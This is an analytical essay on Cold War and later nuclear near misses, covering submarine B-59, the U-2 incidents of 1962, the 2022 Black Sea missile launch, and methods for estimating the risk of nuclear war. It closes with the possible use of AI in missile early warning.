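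The National Security Archive, which has collected evidence on the submarines for twenty years, now says the crisis took place on the conning tower after B-59 surfaced. Its main source is a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. According to Ketov, American aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

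Arkhipov gave his only known public account, *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), a year before he died. He described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower and firing more than 300 shells. The searchlights blinded the men on the bridge, so Savitsky "physically could not give any orders". When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said that a commander might instead have dived at the first burst, and that nobody under water would then have questioned whether the aircraft had been aiming at them, adding, "That is war." He did not mention the nuclear torpedo or anything he had done himself.

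None of these witnesses is ideal. Orlov was not on the tower, and Ketov was not on the submarine. Arkhipov was angry about a newspaper article on the incident and thought the article was part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The report the commanders drafted in December 1962 left out the whole episode. The American chronology records aircraft lighting up and photographing B-59, but it records no gunfire. Peace News, a British pacifist magazine, reads the Soviet testimony differently from the Archive. It finds that all three officers whose accounts it compares, including Orlov, say the order was given while B-59 was submerged.

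In 2002, Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. This objection is weaker now because Ketov, one of those commanders, later said that Savitsky did give it. It seems likely that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo in a moment of fear or anger, and that Arkhipov helped to calm him. The well-known story that two officers voted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused has much less support. *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, a 2002 news report, attributes the story to Orlov, but his published recollections do not mention a vote.

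It is also unclear what Savitsky had authority to do. According to the Archive's 2012 account, the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and made a hole in the hull. Ketov and others recalled less definite rules, and The Maritime Executive's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the crews had no specific instructions. The written orders that Arkhipov quoted allowed conventional weapons in response to "an armed attack", and he thought everything depended on "how you read the situation". By that standard, Savitsky could have fired believing he was following orders.

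On another submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges. In Huchthausen's account, which Burr and Blanton cite, the officer guarding the weapon warned that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov then told his subordinates that he had only wanted to impress the political officer and would not fire the nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did". Orlov thought that an accident, with exhausted men handling weapons amid failing equipment, was a bigger danger than a captain firing without permission.

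### The U-2 over Siberia

At 4 a.m. Washington time on 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby of the US Air Force took off from Alaska in a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. He was flying to the North Pole to collect air samples that might contain traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The mission was routine, and nobody senior in Washington had thought to cancel it. The northern lights kept him from taking proper bearings from the stars, and around noon he flew into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka Peninsula.

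Soviet fighters took off from two bases to intercept him but could not shoot him down. The US Air Force knew where he was because it was listening to Soviet air defence communications (National Security Archive, 2008), but it could not tell him because its ability to listen in was secret. Instead, navigators told him to turn left until he could see Orion's Belt off his right wingtip.

Two American F-102 fighters took off to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet fighters away. Crews had replaced the aircraft's conventional weapons with nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles earlier that week, when Alaska's squadrons went to DEFCON 3, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Scott Sagan, who studied the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), was troubled that the pilots' discipline was then the main control on those missiles. The change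 made sense for stopping Soviet bombers, but it also meant that a rescue mission carried nuclear weapons towards Soviet fighters.

McNamara learned at 1:41 p.m. that the aircraft was missing, an hour and three quarters after the first Soviet fighters took off, and telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. Maultsby, who had run out of fuel by then, glided for nearly an hour and landed in Alaska at 2:25 p.m. Another U-2 had already set off on the same kind of mission, and McNamara ordered it back. Kennedy remarked that there was "always some SOB who doesn't get the word", according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

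Maultsby's flight was an accident, but Soviet officers could not know that. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that they could easily have taken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step". Even a lone reconnaissance aircraft could plausibly be a sign of war, because an air force about to attack would want to know the state of Soviet air defences.

### The U-2 over Cuba

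During the same hours, Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down another U-2 without orders from Moscow, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The Soviet commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, had told Moscow that his forces would use all their air defences "in case of a strike against our sites by American aviation". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Khrushchev and his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, approved this decision later that day, after it had already taken effect.

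Anderson was only taking photographs, but his route over eastern Cuba took him past a Soviet cruise missile unit that had just moved close to the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Vanity Fair reports that the unit's missiles had nuclear warheads and were in a firing position 15 miles from the base. Soviet officers had spent the night expecting an American attack, and Anderson's pictures could have helped guide one. The head of air defence, General Stepan Grechko, tried but failed to reach Pliyev, according to Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016). Grechko and Pliyev's deputy, Leonid Garbuz, then decided to fire on the aircraft before it left.

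The two generals had been authorized to respond to an air strike, and they stretched that authority to cover a flight that might lead to one. Malinovsky later told Pliyev that his men had been too hasty. Cuban gunners, who answered to Fidel Castro, not Moscow, also fired on low-flying American reconnaissance aircraft that day.

Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that American aircraft should bomb any missile site that shot down a U-2. When one was shot down, Kennedy decided to wait. If he had followed the plan, a decision by two generals in Cuba would have led to American strikes on Soviet troops, some of whom had nuclear weapons.

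Pliyev's authority over those weapons was narrower, though its exact limits have been disputed. Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the deployment, claimed in 1992 that Pliyev could have used short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion if he had lost contact with Moscow. According to *Warsaw Pact*, a study of Soviet nuclear command, he never had authority to order the use of nuclear missiles during the crisis. Even if that is right, the shooting down of Anderson's aircraft is a reason to doubt that officers under attack would have obeyed that limit.

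### The alarm at Volk Field

Forces inside the United States were also on alert. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off.

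Sagan, who reconstructed the episode, found that the pilots believed a war had begun, because their superiors had told them there would be no practice alerts at DEFCON 3. They were on their way to take off when the base learned from Duluth that there was no attack. By the usual account, the intruder at Duluth was a bear. An officer stopped the pilots by driving his car onto the runway and flashing its lights.

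The pilots would have been obeying an order that they thought was valid and that no national leader knew about. They would have been looking for Soviet bombers among an unusually large number of American ones, because SAC was keeping more of its B-52s in the air during the crisis. The rule against practice alerts stopped crews from ignoring a real alarm as a drill, but it also made them more likely to believe a false alarm.

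### The missile fired at a British aircraft in 2022

On 29 September 2022, seven months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two Russian Su-27 fighters met a British RC-135 in international airspace over the Black Sea. The RC-135 is an unarmed surveillance aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals and can carry a crew of up to 30. Britain had announced its route in advance. A Russian pilot came close to killing the crew of an aircraft belonging to a nuclear-armed member of NATO, although the incident was not itself a nuclear near miss because no nuclear forces were involved.

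The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, gave the first public account to the British parliament three weeks later (Hansard, 2022). He said one of the fighters had "released a missile in the vicinity" of the aircraft from beyond visual range. Wallace had complained to his Russian counterpart and suspended the patrols. The Russian defence ministry replied that the cause was a technical malfunction. Wallace told parliament that British analysis agreed, and he restarted the patrols with fighter escorts after notifying Russia.

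In April 2023 American officials and a leaked Pentagon document gave a different explanation. Deccan Herald's *Russian jet nearly shot down UK spy plane due to miscommunication* reported that the pilot had misunderstood a radar operator on the ground and thought he had permission to fire. He locked on to the British aircraft and fired, but the missile did not launch properly.

BBC News' *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* (2023) gave more details that September, citing three senior Western defence sources who knew about communications the RC-135 had intercepted. The ground operator had said something like "you have the target". One pilot fired a missile, which launched but missed. The other pilot swore at him and told him he should not have fired, but the first pilot released a second missile anyway, which fell from the wing.

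The later account is more convincing. It explains why there was a missile in the air, and both governments had a reason to call the incident a malfunction, since neither wanted a fight over it. When The War Zone asked about the BBC's report for *Russian Su-27's Missile Missed RC-135 Spy Plane After Deliberate Launch*, Britain's defence ministry did not deny it and said it had always tried to "avoid unnecessary escalation". But the sources are anonymous, and all of them seem to rely on the same intercepted conversation. They also disagree about whether the first missile failed or missed. Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the RAF, suggested that the pilot might have realised his mistake, broken the radar lock on purpose and dropped the second missile to make a malfunction more believable.

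Bagwell also pointed out that NATO controllers use fixed code words for unknown and hostile aircraft, which makes an ordinary phrase less likely to sound like permission to fire. Better wording would not have removed every risk. *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk* (Bowen, 2023) notes that Russia had declared an exclusion zone over much of the Black Sea, which NATO did not accept, and may have been harassing the flights to discourage them. Pilots ordered to intimidate an aircraft are closer to shooting at it than pilots ordered to stay away.

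### When forces contradict their leaders

On the morning of 27 October 1962, Khrushchev publicly offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. A few hours later, his forces killed an American pilot. That evening, Robert Kennedy offered the Soviet ambassador a private bargain while American destroyers kept the Soviet submarine B-59 under water until its batteries ran out. Both leaders were signalling restraint, but each side could see the other acting in ways consistent with preparations for war.

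Actions usually count for more than letters because they are harder to fake, but this is misleading if leaders did not order the actions. Suppose Kennedy's advisers put the chance that Soviet leaders had chosen war at 10%, then heard that a U-2 had been shot down. Suppose also that leaders who wanted war would order a shootdown half the time. If the advisers think a local commander would shoot down the plane without orders only 5% of the time, their estimate should rise to about 53%. If they think he would do so 25% of the time, it should rise only to about 18%.

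These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on knowing that a rival's leaders have loose control of their forces. Jervis argued that governments usually see other states as more centralised and deliberate than they are. Some of Kennedy's advisers took the shooting down of Anderson's aircraft as a decision by Moscow to escalate. Kennedy had learned about Maultsby's flight the same afternoon, so he had a recent example of how little a leader may know about his own air force.

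### Discipline and local judgment

The same cases also give grounds for confidence in the people at the bottom of the chain of command. Arkhipov recognised that what his captain took for an attack was a signal. Shumkov had no intention of firing, and the officer guarding his torpedo insisted on permission from headquarters. An officer at Volk Field used a car to stop the interceptors, and the F-102 pilots in Alaska returned to base with their nuclear missiles. The National Security Archive has reported that the Soviet commander of the nuclear warheads in Cuba later wrote that "Only madmen could unleash a war" with such weapons. Burr and Blanton regard Soviet submarine commanders as highly disciplined and unlikely to have used nuclear weapons deliberately, and they give credit to cool heads, professionalism and "some amount of luck".

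On this view, tighter central control could have made things worse. Savitsky could not reach Moscow that evening, so nobody there could have told him that the aircraft above him were signalling. Arkhipov could tell him because he was standing on the tower and could see them.

But Grechko and Garbuz, the two generals in Cuba, were also experienced officers using local judgment, and they shot down an unarmed aircraft. Arkhipov had seen evidence against an attack, and the officers at Volk Field could check with Duluth. The two generals had a radar track, but they could not find their commander and had only minutes before the aircraft left. A second opinion does not always prevent a mistaken shot either. The Russian pilot fired his second missile after his colleague had objected to the first, and in Cuba the second general agreed to fire.

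## How close the near misses came to war

On the evening of 27 October 1962, the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 may have been minutes from firing a nuclear torpedo. In November 1979 NORAD's screens showed 1,400 incoming missiles, yet the United States was a long way from launching anything. Lists of near misses usually put such cases side by side. Three questions help to separate them:

- How many more steps would have led to nuclear use, such as an officer confirming a warning or a president giving an order?
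- How independent were the remaining barriers? Barriers are independent if the failure of one makes the failure of the others no more likely.
- Would a small change in circumstances have removed those barriers? A change is small if it could easily have happened that day, such as a different officer being on duty.

Whether barriers fail independently can matter more than how many there are. If three independent barriers each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a shared weakness, such as exhaustion or a common computer, also disables all three one time in 50, they fail together about one time in 48. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would hardly help.

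| Case | Steps left before nuclear use | Independence of the barriers | Small change that might have removed them | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-59, 1962 | Two: the crew readies the torpedo, the captain fires | Low: everyone who could object was on the same exhausted boat | Arkhipov sails on another submarine | Very close |
| NORAD test data, 1979 | Four: officers call an attack conference, they brief the president, he orders a launch, crews obey | High: sensor data reached the command posts without passing through the faulty computers | None obvious; a Soviet missile test at the same time would have weakened them | Not close |
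| Petrov, 1983 | Four: he confirms the attack, the General Staff agrees, leaders order a launch, crews obey | Medium: radars would have found nothing, but only some minutes later | Another officer's shift removes the first barrier but not the radars | Fairly close |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Four: NATO raises its real alert, Soviet commanders expect an attack, Moscow orders a strike, crews obey | Low to medium: each side's alert was evidence for the other | Perroots knows what he learned two weeks later, and advises an alert | Uncertain, perhaps fairly close |
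| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Two: Yeltsin orders a launch, crews obey | High: the radar track, the satellites and the lack of a crisis all pointed the same way | None obvious | Not close |

B-59 seems to have come closer to war than the Norwegian rocket incident, although a simple count of the steps left before nuclear use would rank them equally. Yeltsin had several unrelated reasons to wait, while Savitsky had only a few tired colleagues to restrain him.

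Nuclear use would also not necessarily have led to nuclear war. A torpedo from B-59 would have destroyed American warships at sea, and Kennedy would then have had to decide how to respond. He might have held back, as he did when the U-2 was shot down over Cuba. In the other four cases, the first nuclear use would probably have been a missile or air strike on the other alliance, which would have been much harder to contain.

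### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

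Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. One of his cases is from 28 October 1962, when radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Neither the tape nor the satellite would have been a problem alone. Test data also caused NORAD's false alarm in 1979.

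Sagan thought organisations often fail to learn from such errors because reporting them hurts careers and budgets. Officers may hide a mistake, blame a junior technician or describe a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study for the London think tank Chatham House, similarly argues that nuclear organisations tend to treat safety as a matter of culture, which puts the blame on individuals and leaves faults in the system's design unaddressed.

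High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. Their school formed in the 1980s around researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied why aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres had so few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, constant training, freedom for people on the spot to act, and redundancy, meaning that more than one part or person can do the same job. A system with redundancy can be reliable even if its parts are not, as long as they rarely fail together.

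The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for this school, since trained officers compared separate sources and rejected every warning. Leveson (2019) also credits good practice, arguing in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that cautious engineering, including keeping software out of critical functions, prevented a catastrophe in the past. If she is right, the good record depends partly on design habits that later engineers could abandon.

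Sagan replies that redundancy can itself cause failures. In 1980, for example, the false attack warning came from the messages that NORAD sent to check its communication lines. Redundancy can also make people careless, because each assumes that someone else will catch the error.

The two schools also define failure differently, so a record of many faults and no wars fits both theories. High-reliability theorists can point out that no false warning has led to a launch, while Sagan counts the faults that got through several safeguards before someone stopped them.

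It is more useful to compare carrier crews and NORAD officers by what they had practised. A carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and soon finds out when it has made a mistake. NORAD's officers had daily practice at recognising harmless sensor readings, but they had never seen a real attack and had very little experience of judging a warning in a severe crisis. High-reliability theory therefore explains the routine peacetime record well, but it gives much less reason for confidence about a night like 27 October 1962.

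### Luck and caution

Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people are too confident that they can control a nuclear crisis, and that this confidence is itself dangerous. He wants scholars to take luck seriously. On this view, an escape is lucky if the controls leaders relied on did not produce it. For example, in one account of B-59, a signalling officer was blocking the stairway when Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, though no policy had put him there.

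In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues that leaders' caution, rather than luck, explains why no near miss became a war. His argument depends on fear of nuclear war being strong and lasting enough to restrain almost any leader. There is good evidence that it restrained national leaders. Kennedy dropped the plan to bomb the site that had shot down the U-2, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, and Brezhnev chose not to respond to the American alert of 1973.

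Kennedy thought the chance of war in 1962 was "between one in three and even". Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questions whether the threat was that serious. A president who believed those odds had a strong reason to be careful, which supports Tertrais's argument. But Stigler also finds it sobering that a leader would start a confrontation while believing them, so leaders who fear nuclear war may still take large risks of one.

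Caution among leaders also cannot explain how the crisis aboard the submarine B-59 ended, because neither leader was in contact with it. The outcome there depended on subordinates, whose record is mixed. Arkhipov, Petrov and Perroots were all careful, but two Soviet generals in Cuba shot down an unarmed aircraft without permission. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 was only a little lucky if nine in ten officers would have done what he did, but extremely lucky if only one in ten would have. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree mostly about this.

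Pelopidas also co-wrote the Chatham House study, which has probably done more than any other to spread the view that the world has been lucky. It covers 13 cases between 1962 and 2002, four of them from October and November 1962, and leaves out weapon accidents. Lewis and her co-authors conclude that the chance of inadvertent use was higher than most people had thought, and that individuals, "often in disobedience of protocol", prevented the worst.

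The study's general warning is reasonable, but the study is less reliable as a measure of how close each case came to war. It groups together very different dangers, including crises between India and Pakistan, the failed Soviet coup of 1991 and the faulty chip of 1980. It also overstates the role of disobedience. In the five cases in the table, nobody clearly had to break an order to prevent nuclear use. Petrov's job was to judge the warning, and Perroots was advising his commander.

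Popular summaries can present disputed details as fact. Lewis and Aghlani (2016), in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, state that all four Soviet submarines had authority to launch a nuclear attack independently, although the surviving captains disagreed about their instructions. Gavin (2020), a historian who distrusts nuclear alarmism, notes in *How Dangerous?* that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably more than 50 years ago. But he is also wary of people who are certain they know why no such war has happened.

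### What the record leaves out

Most of the known cases are American or Soviet. No case on Chatham House's list involves China, France or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn that this may reflect secrecy, and that the known cases may be only "the visible part of a much larger iceberg". They also point out that Britain and the United States can unfairly look more dangerous than other states because they have released more documents.

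Governments have good reasons to keep near misses quiet, since they embarrass the armed forces, worry allies and may show an enemy where the weak points are. Bennett, a political scientist who examined the use of case studies to assess nuclear risk, stresses that the incentives to hide close calls are strong. He lists 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, or considered or might have considered using them, and, separately, 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised explosions.

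Secrecy has probably kept historians from finding some near misses, but the ones they have found may look worse than they were. Many of the best stories come from people who first told them decades later, and other evidence only partly supports the accounts of Orlov, Gordievsky and Gates. Some witnesses want to have been present at a great event and may exaggerate the danger, while retired officials may play it down to show that they never lost control. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

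The list of near misses also has a selection bias that no archive could fix. By definition, a near miss ended without a nuclear attack, so someone or something stopped it in every case. If a cautious officer had been missing, there would have been a nuclear attack, and the case would not be on the list. Finding such an officer in case after case therefore does not show that one is usually there.

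The worst kind of nuclear war would leave nobody to write its history. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds where the chance of such a war is 0.1% a year, and another 1,000 where it is 3.8%. After 77 years, about 926 of the safer worlds and 50 of the more dangerous ones would have avoided one. Historians in all the surviving worlds would see the same peaceful record. Some would feel very safe, including those in the 50 worlds that still faced a 3.8% risk each year.

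The record still has some value as evidence. Far more of the surviving worlds are safe than dangerous, so many people would conclude that a historian is probably living in a safe one. Others object that he learns very little from this record because he could never have found a different one. This objection is weak for most nuclear wars, because someone would survive to write about them. Historians would have recorded a torpedo fired from B-59 or a small nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan.

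### How people react to a near miss

People who know about a near miss may still take the wrong lesson from it. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, even though only chance had prevented a failure. In further experiments with a simulated task, people who knew of earlier near misses felt safer and chose the riskier option more often than people who did not.

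Whether a near miss encourages risk-taking can depend on how people see it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hazards such as hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

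Senators Hart and Goldwater disagreed with Congress's auditors in much the same way over the false alarms of 1980. The experiments looked at householders deciding whether to flee a hurricane, not generals, so they are only indirect evidence about nuclear crises. Some leaders clearly were frightened into acting. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

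### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war were the same every year, p, the chance of going 77 years without one would be (1 − p)^77.

Statisticians often rule out a value of p if it would have produced the observed record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^77 equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77), or about 3.8%. The record is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any constant annual chance from almost zero up to about 3.8%. These are very different worlds to live in:

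- at 0.1% a year, 77 peaceful years would happen about 93% of the time, and the chance of war in the next 20 years would be about 2%;
- at 1% a year, the figures would be 46% and 18%;
- at 3.8% a year, they would be 5% and 54%.

The calculation shows only that peace so far does not rule out 3.8%, not that 3.8% is likely. It also assumes that the danger never changes, but the chance of war was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. The result is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the average chance.

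The same calculation applies to the near misses. If each of Chatham House's 13 cases had the same chance of ending in nuclear use, the fact that none did is compatible with any chance from near zero to about 21% per case. That range is consistent with both Pelopidas's and Tertrais's views, so counting escapes will not settle their disagreement.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, tries to narrow the range by reasoning in powers of ten. He argues that an estimate of 10% a year is too high, since the world would almost certainly have had a nuclear war by now, and that 0.1% is too low, since it implies that deterrence would last about 1,000 years. That leaves about 1%. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman calls the present risk of full-scale nuclear war unacceptably high. His upper limit is sound arithmetic, but his lower limit depends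 on an intuition that deterrence is unlikely to last 1,000 years.

### Fault trees

Another method is to estimate the probability of each event that would have to happen for a war to start. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its possible causes. Where several events must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, using for each the chance that it happens given that the earlier ones have happened. Where any one of several events would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate if the events are rare and do not overlap.

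*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds such a model for a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. It combines the fault tree with Poisson processes, a standard way to model events that occur at random but at a steady average rate. If the rate is r a year, the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). The main inputs are the chance of a US-Russian crisis, the rate of false alarms and the chance that leaders would launch in response to one.

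A small example with invented numbers shows how the inputs work. Suppose a serious false alarm reaches a national leader once in ten years, and that the two countries are in a crisis 2% of the time. Suppose also that a leader would launch after one such alarm in 1,000 in normal times, and after one in 20 during a crisis. The annual chance of war is then:

0.1 × (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05) = 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

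Half of the danger comes from the 2% of the time spent in crisis. If a leader in a crisis would launch after half of alarms, the annual chance rises to about 1 in 900. Nobody can measure how often a leader would launch, since no leader has ever launched on a false alarm and very few have had to consider it.

The data on alarms are better, but old. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues use American counts of missile display conferences from 1977 to 1983, which ranged from 43 to 255 a year. Little comparable information is public for later years or for the Soviet Union and Russia. The assumption that alarms occur independently is also doubtful. One bad chip caused three false alarms in ten days in 1980, and crises tend to produce several dangerous incidents at once.

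The model is probably more useful for comparing policies than for predicting war. Barrett and colleagues tested two changes, moving each country's missile submarines farther from the other's borders and lowering the alert level for part of the time. Both reduced the risk of inadvertent war in the model. Moving the submarines did so by giving leaders more time to check a warning. The model did not cover deliberate war, which a lower alert level might make more or less likely, and the researchers wanted that studied before anyone adopted either change.

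Governments seem to do little of this work themselves, at least in public. RAND used simple fault trees to describe three paths to an inadvertent nuclear war, and found that the United States did not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, supports the approach but thinks it needs much more research before it can do for deterrence what it has done for nuclear power and spaceflight.

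### Expert forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate the probability directly, without a model. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons and related subjects, and 41 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting political events. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people in a single catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance.

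Spread evenly over about 20 years, those answers come to roughly 1 in 400 and 1 in 2,000 a year, both far below the 3.8% limit. They are not directly comparable with a fault-tree estimate of inadvertent war, because they include wars that a leader chooses and exclude nuclear attacks that kill fewer people.

According to Lewis and colleagues, a 1955 US Army report suggested that an acceptable chance of a hydrogen bomb exploding by accident in the United States was 1 in 100,000 a year. Even the lower figure, the superforecasters' estimate, is about 50 times that, and it is for a far worse event.

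It is hard to say how much weight the forecasts deserve. The experts know more about the weapons, but may have chosen their careers because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved fairly soon, and judging a rare catastrophe over two decades is a different skill. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study of how far the two groups agree, treats their disagreement as a rough measure of the uncertainty. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war as largely intuitive judgments that "span the spectrum from zero to certainty".

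Waiting until 2045 will not help much in judging between the two forecasts either. The experts gave a 95% chance of no nuclear catastrophe by then and the superforecasters gave 99%, so if none happens, the outcome will fit both forecasts.

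## AI in early warning

The risk of inadvertent war depends heavily on how often false alarms reach a national leader and how likely the leader is to launch in response. AI in early warning might stop most false alarms before they reach a leader, but it might also make the leader more inclined to believe those that get through.

### What armed forces use now

Early warning was partly automated long before the current wave of AI. American systems use what Agahi calls semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible missile launches, and people interpret the results. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is a newer addition. The clearest known example is the software Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reject false missile tracks. Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that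 the public does not know how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control. Most of the evidence therefore comes from plans, contracts and speeches.

The Defense Innovation Unit's plan of September 2026 is the most detailed. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and produces results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two. The Unit says existing tools struggle to separate objects flying close together and to keep up with new threats. Each alert would carry a confidence score and might go to an analyst who must approve the next step, to someone who only supervises, or straight into "automated workflows".

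This missile defence project is for operators who must decide quickly where to use scarce interceptors, and Peck does not mention nuclear retaliation. But the infrared satellites that help to aim interceptors also start the warning sequence that ends with the president. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, wants something similar. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that the military must combine data from space sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better, and that the country was "not where we need to be yet". He added that AI would help people with key decisions, not replace them.

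In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear communications from cyberattacks. Their assessment is compatible with Correll's remarks, which described what he would like to have.

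*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, found far more official material on AI and nuclear weapons in the United States than in China or India. In China, a state-owned missile maker began work in 2015 on using deep learning, a form of machine learning, to recognise targets by combining data from several radars. A Chinese air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Indian officials mostly discuss AI for drones and border security. A 2022 report on military AI from India's defence ministry does not contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the United Nations refused to discuss the subject with Saalman.

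Much of the survey is inference. Saalman often starts from what AI could do for a radar or a bomber and suggests that a country has probably used it that way. The survey is therefore better evidence that countries are interested in these uses than that they have working systems.

### The argument for better warning

The hopeful argument has four steps:

- The known false warnings had causes that somebody could have detected at the time, such as a faulty chip or sunlight on clouds.
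- AI can compare more kinds of data than a crew can, and do it faster.
- Crews with such software will therefore reject more false warnings, and reject them sooner.
- Leaders will then face fewer alarms and have more time to think about the rest.

Agahi suggests that software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could also check a sensor's readings for odd patterns that may mean the sensor is failing.

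In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who helped to draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, sets out both sides of the debate. On the hopeful side, he argues that using AI to recognise a launch faster could "buy back time" for a leader, who might then think more slowly and carefully. Relying less on people might also improve the results, because tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes. Armed forces also want their systems to work, so they have good reason to test software thoroughly before trusting it to warn of a nuclear attack.

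Some Chinese scholars are hopeful too. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that better reconnaissance would give more credible information to leaders who distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions.

Horowitz thinks it is too early for evidence to settle the question, but each step of the argument can be examined separately, starting with past false warnings.

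### What software would have needed in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, tries a version of this test in Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. He imagines that an AI trained on the doctrine of the time had the power to launch weapons during the Cuban missile crisis, Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer. He concludes that it might have started a nuclear war in all three cases. Lin notes that nobody has seriously proposed giving AI that power, so it is more useful to ask whether software that only advised the crews would have helped them.

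Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken NORAD's test scenario of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic test includes everything the sensors would report in an attack. This is right if the AI drew all its data from the computers that contained the scenario. It is less convincing if the AI also received the satellite and radar data that went directly to the command posts, because those sensors had detected nothing. To recognize the test, the AI would have needed the direct data or a label marking the scenario as a test. Officers who had the direct data noticed the contradiction within a minute, so AI could not have saved much time.

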